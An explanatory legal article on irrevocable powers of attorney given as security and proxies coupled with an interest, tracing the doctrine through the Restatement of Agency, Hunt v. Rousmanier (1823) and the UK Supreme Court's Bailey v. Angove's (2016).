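# Irrevocable Powers Given as Security and Proxies Coupled with an Interest

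## How an agent's authority ends, and when it cannot be revoked

A power given as security is authority that one person grants to another to protect an interest of the recipient or a third person. For example, a borrower might authorise a bank to sell his warehouse if he stops repaying. An irrevocable proxy is the counterpart in company law. A shareholder gives someone the right to vote his shares and cannot take it back while the interest behind the grant lasts. Both are exceptions to the rule in England and the United States that a person who authorises another to act for him can ordinarily withdraw the authority at any time, even if he has promised in writing not to. Older cases call the exception a "power coupled with an interest", and judges have long disagreed about what sort of interest it requires. The answer matters to lenders, buyers of companies and, more recently, people who entrust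 transactions to software that nobody can stop.

### Agency and actual authority

The ordinary rule on when an agent's authority ends comes from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows that he wants another, the agent, to act for him and under his control, and the agent agrees. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Its Restatements set out common-law rules in numbered sections, which lack the force of statute but carry great weight in American courts.

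Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, gives two everyday examples. A shareholder who cannot attend the annual meeting signs a proxy so that someone else may cast his votes. ("Proxy" means both this authority and the paper that grants it.) A landowner about to leave on a world tour gives a broker a power of attorney, a document that lets the broker sell the land and sign the contract in the owner's name.

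The broker has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the owner has communicated to him that the owner wants him to do so. If the owner signs the document in March but telephones in April to call off the sale, the broker no longer has authority, whatever the document says. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) treats this as central to the agency relationship. She describes an agent as an extension of the principal, never a substitute: the principal can give new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret them in light of what the principal wants now. A trustee, by contrast, manages property for a beneficiary without taking the beneficiary's orders.

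### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

If an agent's authority depends on the principal's present wishes, it presumably ends when those wishes change. Section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's text accordingly lets either the principal or the agent end actual authority by telling the other, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The termination takes effect when the other party has notice of it.

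A promise not to revoke an agent's authority can make the principal liable in damages for revoking it. Lawyers therefore distinguish the power to revoke, which is the ability to end the authority in law, from the right to revoke, which is the freedom to do so without owing damages. An owner who appoints a broker for a year under a contract marked "irrevocable", then dismisses him after two months, has the power to do so but not the right. The broker can no longer sell the land, but he can sue for the commission he would probably have earned in the remaining ten months. As Kleinberger explains, a contract between principal and agent can change their rights and duties but cannot remove the power of either to end the agency, and a court will neither undo the termination nor forbid it by injunction. If the broker had been a friend doing the owner a favour, with no contract, the owner would normally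 have had the right as well as the power.

English law reaches the same result. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016), a dispute over an insolvent wine agent, Lord Sumption traced the rule back to 1797, when Lord Kenyon called powers of attorney "revocable from their nature". Lord Sumption explained that an agent can commit the principal as fully as if the principal had agreed in person, so the relationship rests on confidence and, normally, on undivided loyalty. Courts do not order people to continue such a relationship. Letting a dismissed agent carry on would amount to such an order, as Lord Atkinson had observed in *Frith v Frith* (1906), so the agent can claim only money.

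A principal who revokes an agent's authority may still be bound by what the agent does afterward. A customer who has dealt with the agent for years and has not heard of his dismissal may reasonably believe he still has authority. Until that belief stops being reasonable, the former agent has apparent authority to bind the principal.

### Death, incapacity and bankruptcy

Ordinary authority can also end without anyone deciding to end it. It ends when the agent dies, or when the agent has notice that the principal has died. An agent who sells a car for the principal, unaware that the principal died that morning, has therefore acted with authority. Permanent loss of mental capacity has a similar effect. Authority also lapses when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want him to act.

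The American Law Institute's list deals with bankruptcy under two general rules rather than in a section of its own. The first ends an agent's authority in any circumstances a statute specifies. The second ends the authority of agents of companies and similar bodies, subject to other law, when the body loses its powers or starts a process that will lead to its dissolution. Bankruptcy law takes control of most of an individual debtor's property away from him, so his agent can no longer sell that property either.

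The rule on incapacity works badly for the many people who appoint an agent because they expect to become unable to manage. If a woman with early dementia authorises her son to pay her bills, the common law would end his authority when she loses capacity, which is when she needs it most. A durable power of attorney solves this problem because it survives the principal's incapacity.

Durability changes little else. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), which is typical in this respect, incapacity ends only a power that is not durable, while the principal's death or revocation ends either kind. The mother can dismiss her son for as long as she understands what she is doing. Afterwards she may be unable to, and someone may have to ask a court to step in, but her illness gives the son no claim to keep the job. Section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's text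 allows a written document to confer authority "irrevocably regardless of such loss", meaning loss of capacity. Read together with section 3.10, this is best taken to mean that incapacity will not end the authority, but the principal can still revoke it. The son is still an agent and owes his mother loyalty. A durable power exists for her benefit, whereas a power given as security exists for the benefit of the holder or a third person.

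### The broker and the lender

Two people may have authority to sell the same land and each stand to gain $10,000 from the sale, yet the law treats them quite differently. Suppose the land is worth $200,000 and the owner has promised a broker 5 per cent of the price if he finds a buyer. The owner has also borrowed $10,000 from a lender and authorised her to sell the land and repay herself if he defaults. He defaults, then writes to the broker and the lender to revoke their authority.

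The owner's letter to the broker ends his authority to sell. If the owner had promised to keep him on, the broker has a claim for damages, worth up to $10,000 if he can show that he would have found a buyer at that price. The letter to the lender does not end her authority, so she may still sell, keep what she is owed, and give the owner the rest.

This difference matters less while the owner is solvent, because the broker can collect by suing him and the lender can collect by selling. Even if the law had let the owner revoke the lender's power, she could have sued him on the loan and collected, with more delay and some legal costs.

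Now suppose that the owner is insolvent. The land is all he has, and his unsecured debts, including the broker's $10,000, come to $1.9 million. The lender sells the land for $200,000 and takes her $10,000 first. The other creditors share the remaining $190,000, which is ten cents on the dollar, so the broker receives $1,000. If the owner could have revoked the lender's power, she would have had to share with the other creditors and would have received little more than $1,000. Lenders want a power of sale for this situation, because a claim for damages is a poor substitute when the owner cannot pay.

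The arithmetic leaves out costs and interest, and it assumes that the lender's claim will rank ahead of other creditors' claims in insolvency. A bare power of attorney may not secure that priority, so lenders usually take a mortgage or register a charge as well. A bankruptcy filing can also delay the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall's test in *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823) was stricter about the power itself, requiring the holder to have an interest in the property.

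The broker's $10,000 does not count, even though it gives him a financial stake in keeping his authority, because he only hopes to earn it by using that authority. When the owner signed the contract, there was no debt or title for the authority to protect. The UK Supreme Court treated a creditor with a power to sell land and satisfy his debt as clearly within the exception, and an agent who merely wants to go on earning commission as clearly outside it. Commission the agent has already earned is a harder case. It is a debt like any other, and Lord Sumption thought that an agent's authority might be irrevocable if the parties clearly meant it to secure that debt.

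### Sections 3.12 and 3.13 of the Restatement

The American Law Institute defines the exception in section 3.12. A power given as security looks like ordinary authority, because the principal uses the same words and often the same printed document, but it has a different purpose. It is "held for the benefit of the holder or a third person" and is given "to protect a legal or equitable title or to secure the performance of ...".

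The lender's power secures the borrower's duty to repay. A power might instead protect a title, for example when a buyer has paid for land but the seller has not yet signed the transfer. Courts may already treat the buyer as owner in equity, although the register still lists the seller. A power to sign in the seller's name lets the buyer complete his title without the seller's help.

Two further conditions narrow the class. First, the duty must be separate from those a principal owes his agent simply because of the agency. This excludes the broker, whose only claim is to payment for his services. On its face, it may also exclude commission already earned, which would make the American rule narrower on this point than Lord Sumption's. Second, the principal must grant the power when the duty or title arises, or in return for something. If a borrower takes out a loan in January and gives the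 lender a power of sale in March, he can revoke the power unless the lender gave him something in exchange, such as another six months to pay.

A power given as security can be held by someone other than the person it protects. In many American states, a borrower grants the power of sale to a trustee, who sells the property on the lender's behalf if the borrower defaults. The power is just as irrevocable as if the lender held it, even though the trustee has no stake in it.

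A shareholder may give a voting proxy as security in the same way as any other power, and may also make it irrevocable by complying with the relevant company statute.

Under Section 3.13, such a power ends mainly when the obligation is discharged or, for a proxy, when the interest that supports it ends. The borrower can therefore always end the power by paying. The power also ends if using it becomes illegal or impossible, or if the person it benefits gives it up. A trustee who holds it for a lender cannot surrender it without the lender's consent.

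Most of the events that finish an ordinary agency leave the power standing, unless the parties have agreed otherwise:

| Event | Ordinary authority | Durable power of attorney | Power given as security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal revokes | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| Principal loses capacity | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Principal dies | Ends | Ends | Continues if it secures a duty that survives him |
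| Agent or holder dies | Ends | Ends, unless the document provides a successor | Continues, unless the death ends the protected interest |
| Principal pays the secured debt | Does not apply | Does not apply | Ends |

### An agent in form only

Many lawyers conclude that the holder of such a power is not really an agent. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and follow his lawful instructions, but the lender in the example need do neither. If the owner asks her to wait until spring, when prices may be higher, she can refuse because she wants her money now. Other law may require her to sell fairly, and she must account for the surplus, but she need not put the owner's interests before her own. DeMott, who was the reporter (principal drafter) of the Restatement (Third), considers loyalty and control essential to agency, so a relationship that lacks either one is not agency, whatever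 the document calls it.

This also explains why the usual objection to irrevocability has little force here. Courts refuse to keep a dismissed agent in place because they will not prolong a relationship of personal loyalty against the principal's will, but the lender never promised that kind of loyalty. *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, the standard English treatise, goes further and confines the exception to arrangements that use the form of agency for a different purpose, namely giving the "agent" a security or other interest.

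Lord Sumption, speaking for the UK Supreme Court, thought this too narrow. He accepted it as a description of the simplest cases, in which a creditor sells land and pays himself. But he saw no reason in principle why a true agent, acting for the principal, should not also have an interest of his own that makes his authority irrevocable. The American Law Institute's section 3.12 instead treats a power given as security as distinct from any authority that the same person has as an agent. For example, a bank might collect the rents of a building for its owner and also hold a power to sell the building if he defaults on his mortgage. The owner can dismiss the bank as rent collector at any time, and the bank owes him loyalty while it collects the rents, but the power of sale lasts until he has paid off the mortgage.

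## Hunt v. Rousmanier (1823): a lender's power to sell two ships

In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lender's authority to sell a borrower's interests in two ships ended when the borrower died. Clement Hunt had lent money to Lewis Rousmanier, a Rhode Island shipowner, and had taken written authority to sell the interests if Rousmanier failed to repay. Rousmanier died insolvent four months after the first loan. Chief Justice Marshall's opinion is the source of the strict American definition of a "power coupled with an interest". Under the American Law Institute's rule, by contrast, a lender's power of sale survives the borrower's death for as long as the debt remains.

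### The loans and the lawyer's advice

Hunt originally agreed to take a share in a voyage by one of Rousmanier's vessels, then withdrew. Rousmanier complained that he had already committed himself to buying the cargo, so Hunt offered to lend him money instead. This account comes from the evidence in *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (November 1823), when the Circuit Court for the District of Rhode Island heard the case again after Marshall's ruling.

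In January 1820 Hunt lent Rousmanier $1,450. Rousmanier signed two promissory notes on 11 January and, two or four days later (the law reports differ), a power of attorney over a three-quarter interest in the brig *Nereus*, which was then at sea. It authorised Hunt to sell the interest to himself or to anyone else, and to collect the insurance money if the ship was lost. The power was expressly collateral security and would become void when Rousmanier paid the notes. If he did not pay, Hunt could deduct the debt and his expenses from the proceeds but had to return the rest. On 21 March Hunt lent another $700 and received a similar power over Rousmanier's interest in the schooner *Industry*.

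Rousmanier had offered Hunt a mortgage or a bill of sale, a document that transfers ownership of goods. Hunt did not want to become an owner because he would have had to take out papers in his own name at the custom house and give bonds for the vessel, and he might have had to answer for other people's breaches of the revenue laws. The lawyer Benjamin Hazard advised that an irrevocable power of attorney would be just as good a security and would avoid these problems. Hazard later testified that Hunt asked him several times whether he was quite certain. Before the second loan, Hunt asked him again and got the same answer.

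Rousmanier repaid $200 in April, which left $1,950 outstanding before interest, and died on 6 May. When the ships came home, Hunt tried to sell Rousmanier's interests in them. The administrators of the estate forbade the sale because they believed the ships now had to go towards paying all the creditors. Hunt sued to make them join in the sale. Justice Joseph Story, sitting in the circuit court, dismissed the claim in 1821, and Hunt appealed.

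### Why the power ended when Rousmanier died

Marshall first observed that the document contained no words transferring any part of the ship to Hunt. It only allowed him to sell the ship and sign the bill of sale in Rousmanier's name, so Rousmanier would remain the owner until Hunt sold it.

Marshall reasoned that title ordinarily passes only by a conveyance in the owner's name. Someone who signs for the owner can do only what the owner could do himself. A dead man cannot convey a ship, so nobody can convey it in his name, and Marshall called a deed of that kind "a manifest absurdity". Rousmanier's promise that the power would be irrevocable did not help the lender, because the obstacle was Rousmanier's death, not a change of mind.

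The law books agreed that a power "coupled with an interest" was an exception and survived the death of the person who gave it. Marshall held that this meant an interest in the ship itself, not in the money that a sale would bring. If the owner transfers title along with the power, the holder can sell in his own name because he already has the title, and it no longer matters whether the original owner is alive.

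Marshall first argued from the word "coupled" that an interest in the sale proceeds did not count. A power and an interest are coupled only if they exist together, he reasoned, but an interest in the proceeds arises when the holder sells, and the sale uses up the power. This is not very convincing, because Rousmanier owed Hunt the money before any sale, so the debt and the power did exist together. The argument works only if one has already decided that a debt is not the right kind of interest.

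He had a better argument from cases involving a third person. Suppose a lender will advance money only if somebody has power to sell the borrower's ship and repay the loan from the proceeds. The borrower might give that power to the lender or to the lender's brother. If the test were a personal stake in the proceeds, the lender's power would survive the borrower's death but the brother's would not, even though the lender had relied on it just as much. Now suppose the borrower transfers the ship itself to the brother, with power to sell it for the lender's benefit. Lawyers in 1823 had no doubt that the brother's power survived, although he gained nothing from a sale. His title to the ship explains that result, since he had no stake in the proceeds.

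This shows that the holder's own stake is the wrong test, but it doesn't prove that title is the right one. A court could instead ask whether the power secures a debt to anybody, which would give the same result for the lender and his brother.

Wills posed a possible problem for Marshall, since executors regularly sell a dead person's land under a power in the will. According to the headnote to Story's first ruling, *Hunt v. Ennis* (Circuit Court, D. Rhode Island, June 1821), even a "naked" power, one with no interest attached, may be exercisable only after its giver's death. Marshall replied that the law gives a will an effect after death that it does not give to an ordinary deed, and that the buyer takes his title under the will. That is true, but the absurdity looks less absolute because the law can let one person dispose of a dead person's property when there is a reason to.

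### What a mortgage would have changed

At that time, a mortgage of a ship transferred title to the lender, subject to the borrower's right to recover it by repaying the debt. If Hunt had taken a mortgage of the *Nereus* with a power of sale, his power would have been joined to an interest in the ship itself. After Rousmanier's death, he could have sold that interest in his own name, repaid himself and handed any surplus to the administrators.

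The administrators sold Rousmanier's interest in the *Industry* for $582.50, less a commission of 2.5 per cent, which left about $568. Hunt could have put all of that towards his $700 loan if he had held a valid mortgage, but without one he had to share it with the estate's other creditors. If the estate paid ten cents on the dollar, for example, his $700 claim would have brought him $70.

Hunt might also have saved his position by taking possession of the ships while Rousmanier was alive. In *Knapp v. Alvord*, a later New York case, an owner gave a creditor both a stock of goods and a power to sell it, and the power survived the owner's death because the creditor had possession of the goods. But Hazard had recommended the power of attorney partly because it would spare Hunt from taking possession when the ships arrived. Hunt avoided the burdens of ownership by leaving the ships with Rousmanier,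 so he did not own them when Rousmanier died.

### Revocation while the borrower is alive

Marshall's definition covers only what happens to the power when the borrower dies. He favored lenders much more on whether a living borrower can cancel it. Citing the English case *Walsh v. Whitcomb*, he accepted that when a power forms part of a contract and secures money, the law treats it as irrevocable even if the document does not say so. If Rousmanier had written to Hunt in April to withdraw the power, the letter would have had no effect.

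Applied to the *Nereus*, Marshall's opinion produces these results:

| Hunt's position | Rousmanier tries to revoke | Rousmanier dies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, selling for Rousmanier's benefit | Power ends | Power ends |
| Lender with a power of sale but no title | Power continues | Power ends |
| Lender with a mortgage and a power of sale | Power continues | Power continues |

Hunt's power belonged in the middle row. Using Marshall's definition as the test for every irrevocable power would leave out that row and let a living borrower cancel a security that Marshall would have upheld.

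In *Terwilliger v. Ontario, Carbondale and Scranton Railroad Company* (1896), the New York Court of Appeals heard a dispute over payment for railway ties. Terwilliger had cut timber on Wheeler's land without permission. According to the railway, Terwilliger then told Wheeler to sell it some ties and keep the proceeds as payment for the timber. Terwilliger later delivered the ties to the railway himself. The railway paid Wheeler, and Terwilliger sued the railway for the price.

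Wheeler had no title to the ties and did not possess them, so his authority fell outside Marshall's definition. Chief Judge Andrews held that it could still be irrevocable. If Wheeler had given something in return for it, such as holding off from pursuing his lumber, Terwilliger could not withdraw it and the payment to Wheeler was good. It did not matter that the two men had put nothing in writing. The evidence of their agreement was contradictory, so the court ordered a new trial.

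Andrews also thought English and American judges differed more in their words than in their results. In *Watson v. King*, Lord Ellenborough had considered a creditor's power to sell a ship, on facts very like those in *Hunt*. He called the power coupled with an interest, which Marshall would not have done, but still held that it ended when the owner died.

### The claim for a replacement security

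Hunt also argued that, even if the power had ended, a court of equity should give him something in its place. Courts of equity could correct documents and order people to carry out their agreements, whereas courts of law mostly awarded money. Both sides' arguments survive because Hunt's lawyer, Henry Wheaton, was also the Court's reporter and printed his own speech along with his opponent's in *Reports of Cases Argued and Adjudged in the Supreme Court* (1823).

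Wheaton argued that the parties had agreed on a lasting security over the ships but had picked a poor instrument for it, so the agreement remained unperformed. Hunter, for the administrators, answered that Hunt had been free to take a mortgage and had turned it down. He said the power of attorney contained exactly what both men intended, and that they had misunderstood only its legal effect. He thought a rule that excused people from knowing the law would be unsafe.

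The U.S. Supreme Court found this point more difficult. Both men had clearly misunderstood the law, and Marshall could find no decided case exactly like theirs, but he was unwilling to hold that a court of equity could do nothing for Hunt. The Court therefore reversed the dismissal, even though it had rejected Hunt's argument about the power. Because other creditors stood to lose, it sent the case back so that the administrators could answer on the facts.

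Story heard the evidence in November 1823 and dismissed Hunt's claim again. He accepted Hazard's account of the advice, but he now gave more weight to the insolvency. All of Rousmanier's honest creditors were going to lose money, and the general rule in that situation was to treat them equally. Hunt was asking for priority over the others based on a security that no longer existed, and to grant it the court would have to make him a mortgagee when he had chosen not to be one.

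Hunt's lawyers had tried to answer this objection two years earlier, in *Hunt v. Rousmaniere* (Circuit Court, D. Rhode Island, November 1821). They said the other creditors had lent on Rousmanier's personal credit and had never bargained for the ships, while Hunt had refused to lend on those terms. They also argued that Hunt's loan had increased the funds available to the other creditors by the amount he now wanted secured. The argument has some force, since a creditor who insists on security usually accepts a bargain that an unsecured lender did not make. But it assumes that Hunt had obtained security that would survive Rousmanier's death, which was the point in dispute.

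The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Hunt v. Rhodes* (1828) and ended there. Justice Bushrod Washington distinguished a document that fails to carry out an agreement from an agreement that turns out badly. If Hunt and Rousmanier had agreed on "a security as good as a mortgage" and Hazard had drafted something weaker, a court would have corrected the mistake. But they had taken advice and agreed on this particular instrument, and Rousmanier had delivered it.

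Washington considered what would have happened if Rousmanier had taken the money, then refused to sign the power and offered a mortgage instead. No court could have forced Hunt to accept the mortgage, and Hunt could not have demanded one if Rousmanier had refused to sign anything. The court could not have rewritten the bargain while Rousmanier was alive, and his death did not allow it to do so. Washington accepted that courts might grant relief from some plain mistakes of law, but not in this case. He added that the other creditors had at least as good a claim to fairness as Hunt did.

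The result is hard on a careful lender. Hunt lost because he had asked which document to use and settled on one. He would have been in a stronger position if he had left the choice open and stipulated only for good security.

### Form and purpose

Most criticism of Marshall's test starts from the fact that Hunt and Rousmanier wanted the power of attorney to do what a mortgage would have done. Hazard told them the two were equivalent. If he had added a sentence transferring the interest in the *Nereus* to Hunt as security, the power would have survived. Andrews remarked in 1896 that the distinction "seems technical", but he followed it and thought it at least gave effect to the parties' intention when they had transferred an interest.

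Warren Seavey, an American law professor, took the objection further in a 1922 article on whether such powers end at death. He called them proprietary powers, meaning that the holder owns them as a kind of property. A lender who sells under one is using his own right, he argued, so it is a mistake to treat the lender as the borrower's representative and conclude that his power ends when the borrower dies. Seavey thought the important question was why the borrower had granted the power, and the answer was the same whether or not the borrower had used words of transfer.

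This also suggests a reply to Marshall's point about a dead man's deed. When an owner dies, his property passes to his heirs or administrators. If the power is a right that already burdens the ship, they take the ship subject to it. The lender's sale then transfers the title they now hold, so the deed doesn't have to be treated as if the dead man had signed it.

Seavey later served as a reporter for the American Law Institute's work on agency, and the Restatements moved toward his view. The first, in 1933, adopted the name "power given as security" for a power that secured a duty or protected a title. The holder no longer needed an estate in the property. The second, in 1958, kept this approach, as does section 3.12 of the current Restatement.

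Hunt would do better under the modern rule. Rousmanier gave him the powers in return for loans, and the duty to repay survived Rousmanier's death as a claim against the estate, so Hunt's authority to sell would have survived too. That would not settle whether he could have kept the proceeds ahead of the other creditors.

### Notice to other creditors

That separate question also offers some support for Marshall's result. A merchant considering a loan to Rousmanier in April 1820 could see that he owned large shares in two ships, but not the two private papers in Hunt's desk. Hunter warned the Court about secret powers to sell ships, granted with no change in the ships' papers and no notice to the government or to other merchants. Story later observed, similarly, that the other creditors might have relied on Rousmanier's apparently unencumbered ownership.

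The administrators believed that an open transfer of the ships, which were most of Rousmanier's visible property, would have destroyed his credit and stopped his business. If they were right, the secrecy that suited Hunt also helped Rousmanier to go on borrowing. They also found among his papers a bill of sale for the *Nereus*, in his handwriting, made out to William Bateman and dated the day before Rousmanier died. Rousmanier never delivered it. If he had, and if Bateman had paid without knowing about Hunt, Bateman could probably have kept the ship. Andrews pointed out in *Terwilliger* that a holder who has neither title nor possession may lose everything to an honest buyer.

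Marshall's rule also matters most when other creditors need protection, because losing a power of sale harms a lender little unless the estate is insolvent, in which case he ranks equally with creditors who may never have heard of the power.

But Marshall did not rely on notice, and it does not explain where he drew his line. His test would have allowed a secret mortgage but not a power of attorney entered in a public register. Transferring title to a lender does not in itself notify anyone. As Andrews noted, the common law had allowed even an oral mortgage of goods that stayed in the borrower's hands, although leaving them there was a sign of possible fraud. Other creditors got reliable protection when statutes made unregistered mortgages void against them.

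It is also strange to start protecting creditors only when the borrower dies. Suppose the notes had fallen due and Hunt had sold the *Nereus* on 5 May, the day before Rousmanier died. On Marshall's reasoning he had an irrevocable power to do so, and the other creditors would have been just as surprised to learn of it. A day later, they would have shared the ship's value with him. Concern for people who cannot see a private power is a good reason to make lenders register their security or take possession, but a poor reason to make a lender's rights depend on whether the borrower is still alive.

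## Bailey v. Angove's (2016): an insolvent wine agent and the English test

The modern English test for irrevocable authority is easier to meet than the one Marshall set in *Hunt*, because the holder does not need an interest in the property itself. A debt owed to the holder is enough, if the parties agreed that the authority would be irrevocable and meant it to secure the debt. The UK Supreme Court set out the test in *Bailey v. Angove's* (2016), where an Australian winemaker and the liquidators of its British agent both claimed the right to collect money from customers. The agent had earned commission it had not yet received, but it lost because nothing in the contract made its authority to collect the money a security for that commission.

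### The unpaid invoices

Angove's is a family-owned winemaker in Renmark, South Australia. An English company, D&D Wines International, had represented it in Britain since 1990. D&D bought some of the wine and resold it on its own account, and sold the rest as Angove's agent for commission. On 21 April 2012 D&D went into administration, a procedure that puts an insolvent company under the control of an outside professional. Two customers, Direct Wines and PLB, still owed A$874,928.81 for wine they had bought from Angove's through D&D.

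Two days later Angove's ended the agreement, which allowed either side to terminate immediately if the other became insolvent. Its notice also withdrew D&D's authority to collect from the two customers. Angove's said it would collect the money itself and pay D&D its commission separately. As the High Court explained in *In the Matter of D & D Wines International Limited* (2013), a customer who paid D&D after learning of this notice would still have owed Angove's the price. The two sides therefore agreed to hold the customers' payments in escrow until the courts decided who should have them.

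D&D went into liquidation in July. Its liquidators said they could collect the whole A$874,928.81 and deduct the commission. Angove's would then have to claim the rest as an unsecured creditor.

Lord Sumption took the commission as 5 per cent, which comes to about A$43,700 and leaves about A$831,200 for Angove's. If Angove's had the right to collect, it would keep the A$831,200 and pay D&D the rest. If the liquidators had the right, Angove's would have only a claim for A$831,200 against an insolvent company. Had D&D paid its creditors ten cents on the dollar, for example, Angove's would have received about A$83,000. (The true commission was slightly lower. The High Court's judgment gives a rate of 3 per cent for the bulk wine sold to PLB, which brings the total nearer A$38,000.)

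Angove's had already lost a smaller sum in this way. Direct Wines had paid D&D A$14,430 before the notice, and the High Court refused to let Angove's set that money against the commission it owed. The contract did not make D&D hold customers' payments on trust, so D&D owned the money and merely owed Angove's a debt. The UK Supreme Court later rejected an argument that D&D's insolvency would itself have created a trust over the later payments. Angove's therefore needed its revocation to be effective.

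### The Court of Appeal's mistake

The liquidators first argued that D&D had bought all the wine and resold it, which would have made Angove's an ordinary unpaid seller. The High Court disagreed because the contract distinguished wine D&D bought for itself from wine it sold on commission. The liquidators then accepted that D&D had been an agent and argued that its authority to collect the price had survived the notice.

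Their argument relied on how D&D was paid under the contract. For each shipment, Angove's sent D&D an invoice and a credit note for D&D's commission. One invoice for A$43,836 came with a credit note for A$2,191.80. D&D had to collect the full price from the customer, keep the commission and send the remaining A$41,644.20 to Angove's. It had to pay Angove's within 90 days of the date on the shipping document, even if the customer had not paid by then.

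The liquidators won in the Court of Appeal in *Bailey & Anor v Angove's Pty Ltd* (2014). Lord Justice Patten reasoned that D&D still had to pay Angove's for wine delivered before the termination, so it must have kept the right to collect from the customers who had bought it. He thought the duty to pay and the right to collect "go hand in hand". He accepted that a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority, but said the rule "must yield to what the parties have agreed".

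Lord Sumption thought this applied only half the test. A principal can revoke an agent's authority even after expressly promising not to, so it cannot be enough to find such a promise in the contract. The UK Supreme Court required two things:

1. The parties must have agreed that the authority would be irrevocable.
2. They must have intended it to secure an interest of the agent, which can be either a right in property or a liability, usually a debt, that someone owes him.

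The authority then lasts as long as the interest does. A court can infer the agreement from the rest of the contract, but not simply because the agent has both an authority and an interest. The parties must have meant the authority to secure the interest.

### Why D&D's authority met neither condition

The contract did not say that D&D's authority was irrevocable, although one sentence would have been enough. Clause 22 made D&D "responsible for collecting payment", which describes a duty. Clause 37 preserved each side's accrued rights after termination, but it did not turn this duty into a right.

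Customers could also pay Angove's directly. If Direct Wines had done so, D&D would have had no money from which to deduct its commission and no ground for complaint. It is hard to regard an authority as security if a customer can make it useless by paying the principal instead.

D&D also did not need to collect the price to earn its commission. It became entitled to the commission when it made a sale, and if the customer paid Angove's, Angove's had to pay D&D. Deducting the commission from the price was safer for D&D, especially if Angove's became insolvent. But an agent's wish to keep his authority, even for a good financial reason, does not show that the principal gave it to him as security.

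The liquidators had a stronger argument based on the 90-day deadline. An agent who has to pay for the wine whether or not the customer does would seem to need a way to collect from the customer. Lord Sumption answered that D&D did not need Angove's authority for this. Once D&D had paid Angove's, it would have discharged the customer's debt and could recover the money in its own right under the law of unjust enrichment. That right would have protected a solvent D&D, but it did not help the liquidators, because D&D had not paid Angove's for these shipments and could not do so.

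Angove's was also unlikely to have agreed to the irrevocable authority that the liquidators claimed. It would have protected D&D's 5 per cent if Angove's became insolvent, but put the other 95 per cent at risk if D&D became insolvent. Both companies had considered insolvency and had given each other the right to terminate the agreement immediately if it happened.

That last argument depends partly on what happened to the money after D&D received it. A lender who sells a house to recover a small debt also handles far more money than she is owed, but she is usually solvent and will return the surplus. D&D could mix the surplus with its own money and lose it. If D&D had wanted security for its commission, the contract could have made D&D's authority irrevocable for that purpose and required customers to pay only D&D. Angove's could then have protected itself by requiring D&D to keep the other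 95 per cent in a separate trust account.

### Walsh, Smart and Frith

Lord Sumption took the requirement of an interest from *Walsh v. Whitcomb* (1797), in which a debtor had given his creditor a power of attorney solely to satisfy an existing debt. Lord Kenyon made an exception to revocability for any power of attorney "necessary to effectuate any security". In *Gaussen And Others v W Morton And E Morton* (1830), a debtor authorised his creditor to sell some land and discharge the debt, and the court held that the debtor could not revoke the authority.

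*Smart and another v Sandars and Others* (1848), in the Court of Common Pleas, was a harder case. An owner sent grain to a factor, a merchant who sells other people's goods, and the factor later lent him money on the credit of the grain. The owner failed to repay the loan when asked and ordered the factor not to sell. The court held that the factor had no right to disobey, even though selling would have been a sound use of his discretion.

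Chief Justice Wilde accepted that an authority is irrevocable if the principal gives it, in return for something, to secure a benefit to the agent. But he held that this does not cover an authority given independently, where the agent's interest arises "afterwards, and incidentally only". Suppose the grain arrives in January and the factor lends the owner £500 in March. In January the owner only wants someone to sell his grain, and there is no loan for the authority to secure, so he can still revoke it after March. The result should be different if the factor asks, when making the loan, for authority to sell the grain to recover the £500, and the owner agrees.

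D&D's authority and its right to commission came from the same contract, so timing was not its difficulty. But *Smart* also shows that an agent can have authority to sell, be owed a debt by his principal and have goods worth enough to pay it, and still have no security.

The other condition, that the parties agree to make the authority irrevocable, comes from two Privy Council decisions, *Esteban de Comas v. Prost and Kohler* (1865) and *Frith v. Frith* (1906). Lord Sumption thought it almost self-evident. For example, a debtor who tells his creditor to sell some land "until further notice" has kept the right to stop him, however much the debtor owes.

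### Loyalty and commission

The point about loyalty in *Frith* explains why a principal can normally dismiss his agent, and Lord Sumption used it to explain the exception too. When the parties agree that an agent will have a financial interest in the work beyond his pay, they compromise his loyalty to that extent, so the court has less reason to let the principal dismiss him.

The loyalty argument only partly explains why the authority should be irrevocable, because an agent with a conflict of interest may be the one a principal most wants to dismiss. The argument removes an objection to irrevocable authority but doesn't supply a reason to uphold it. That reason is presumably the creditor's bargain. He lent money, or waited for repayment, because he could pay himself without the debtor's further cooperation, and the debtor should not be able to keep the benefit of the loan while withdrawing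 the security.

It also explains why the hope of earning commission is not enough, since an agent with only that hope has not lent anything on the strength of his authority. If that hope counted, a principal could hardly ever dismiss a paid agent who had a contract. Lord Sumption cited *Doward, Dickson & Co v. Williams & Co* (1890) and *Temple Legal Protection v. QBE Insurance* (2009) for this rule. Temple had authority to arrange insurance for QBE and could keep its commission out of the premiums, but the court found that it had no security or property right.

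D&D was in a stronger position than Temple in one respect, because it had already earned the commission it wanted to collect. That debt could have supported an irrevocable authority, but the parties had not shown clearly enough that they intended to create one.

### Whether a true agent can have irrevocable authority

The treatise *Bowstead and Reynolds* limits the exception to agents in form only. D&D would have failed at once under that limit, because it was plainly selling wine for Angove's. Francis Reynolds, after whom the treatise is partly named, was one of the barristers in the appeal.

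Lord Sumption rejected this view, relying on *Smart*. The factor in that case was a true agent, employed to sell the owner's grain, but he also wanted to recover money he had lent the owner. Lord Sumption thought the factor would clearly have won if he had made the loans as part of the same bargain that gave him his authority. If so, English law had since 1848 allowed an agent to act for both his principal and himself under an authority that the principal could not revoke.

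This fits ordinary commerce better than the treatise's rule does. A merchant who finances a farmer's crop and also sells it should not have to pretend that he is selling only for himself. But his two roles can conflict. Suppose prices are low in autumn and the farmer wants to wait until spring, while the merchant wants his money now. An ordinary agent would have to wait, but a lender with a power of sale could sell at once. The merchant is both, and the UK Supreme Court did not have to decide what someone in that position should do. The American approach is clearer because it treats the agency and the security as two separate authorities, so the farmer can end the agency but the merchant can still sell to recover his loan.

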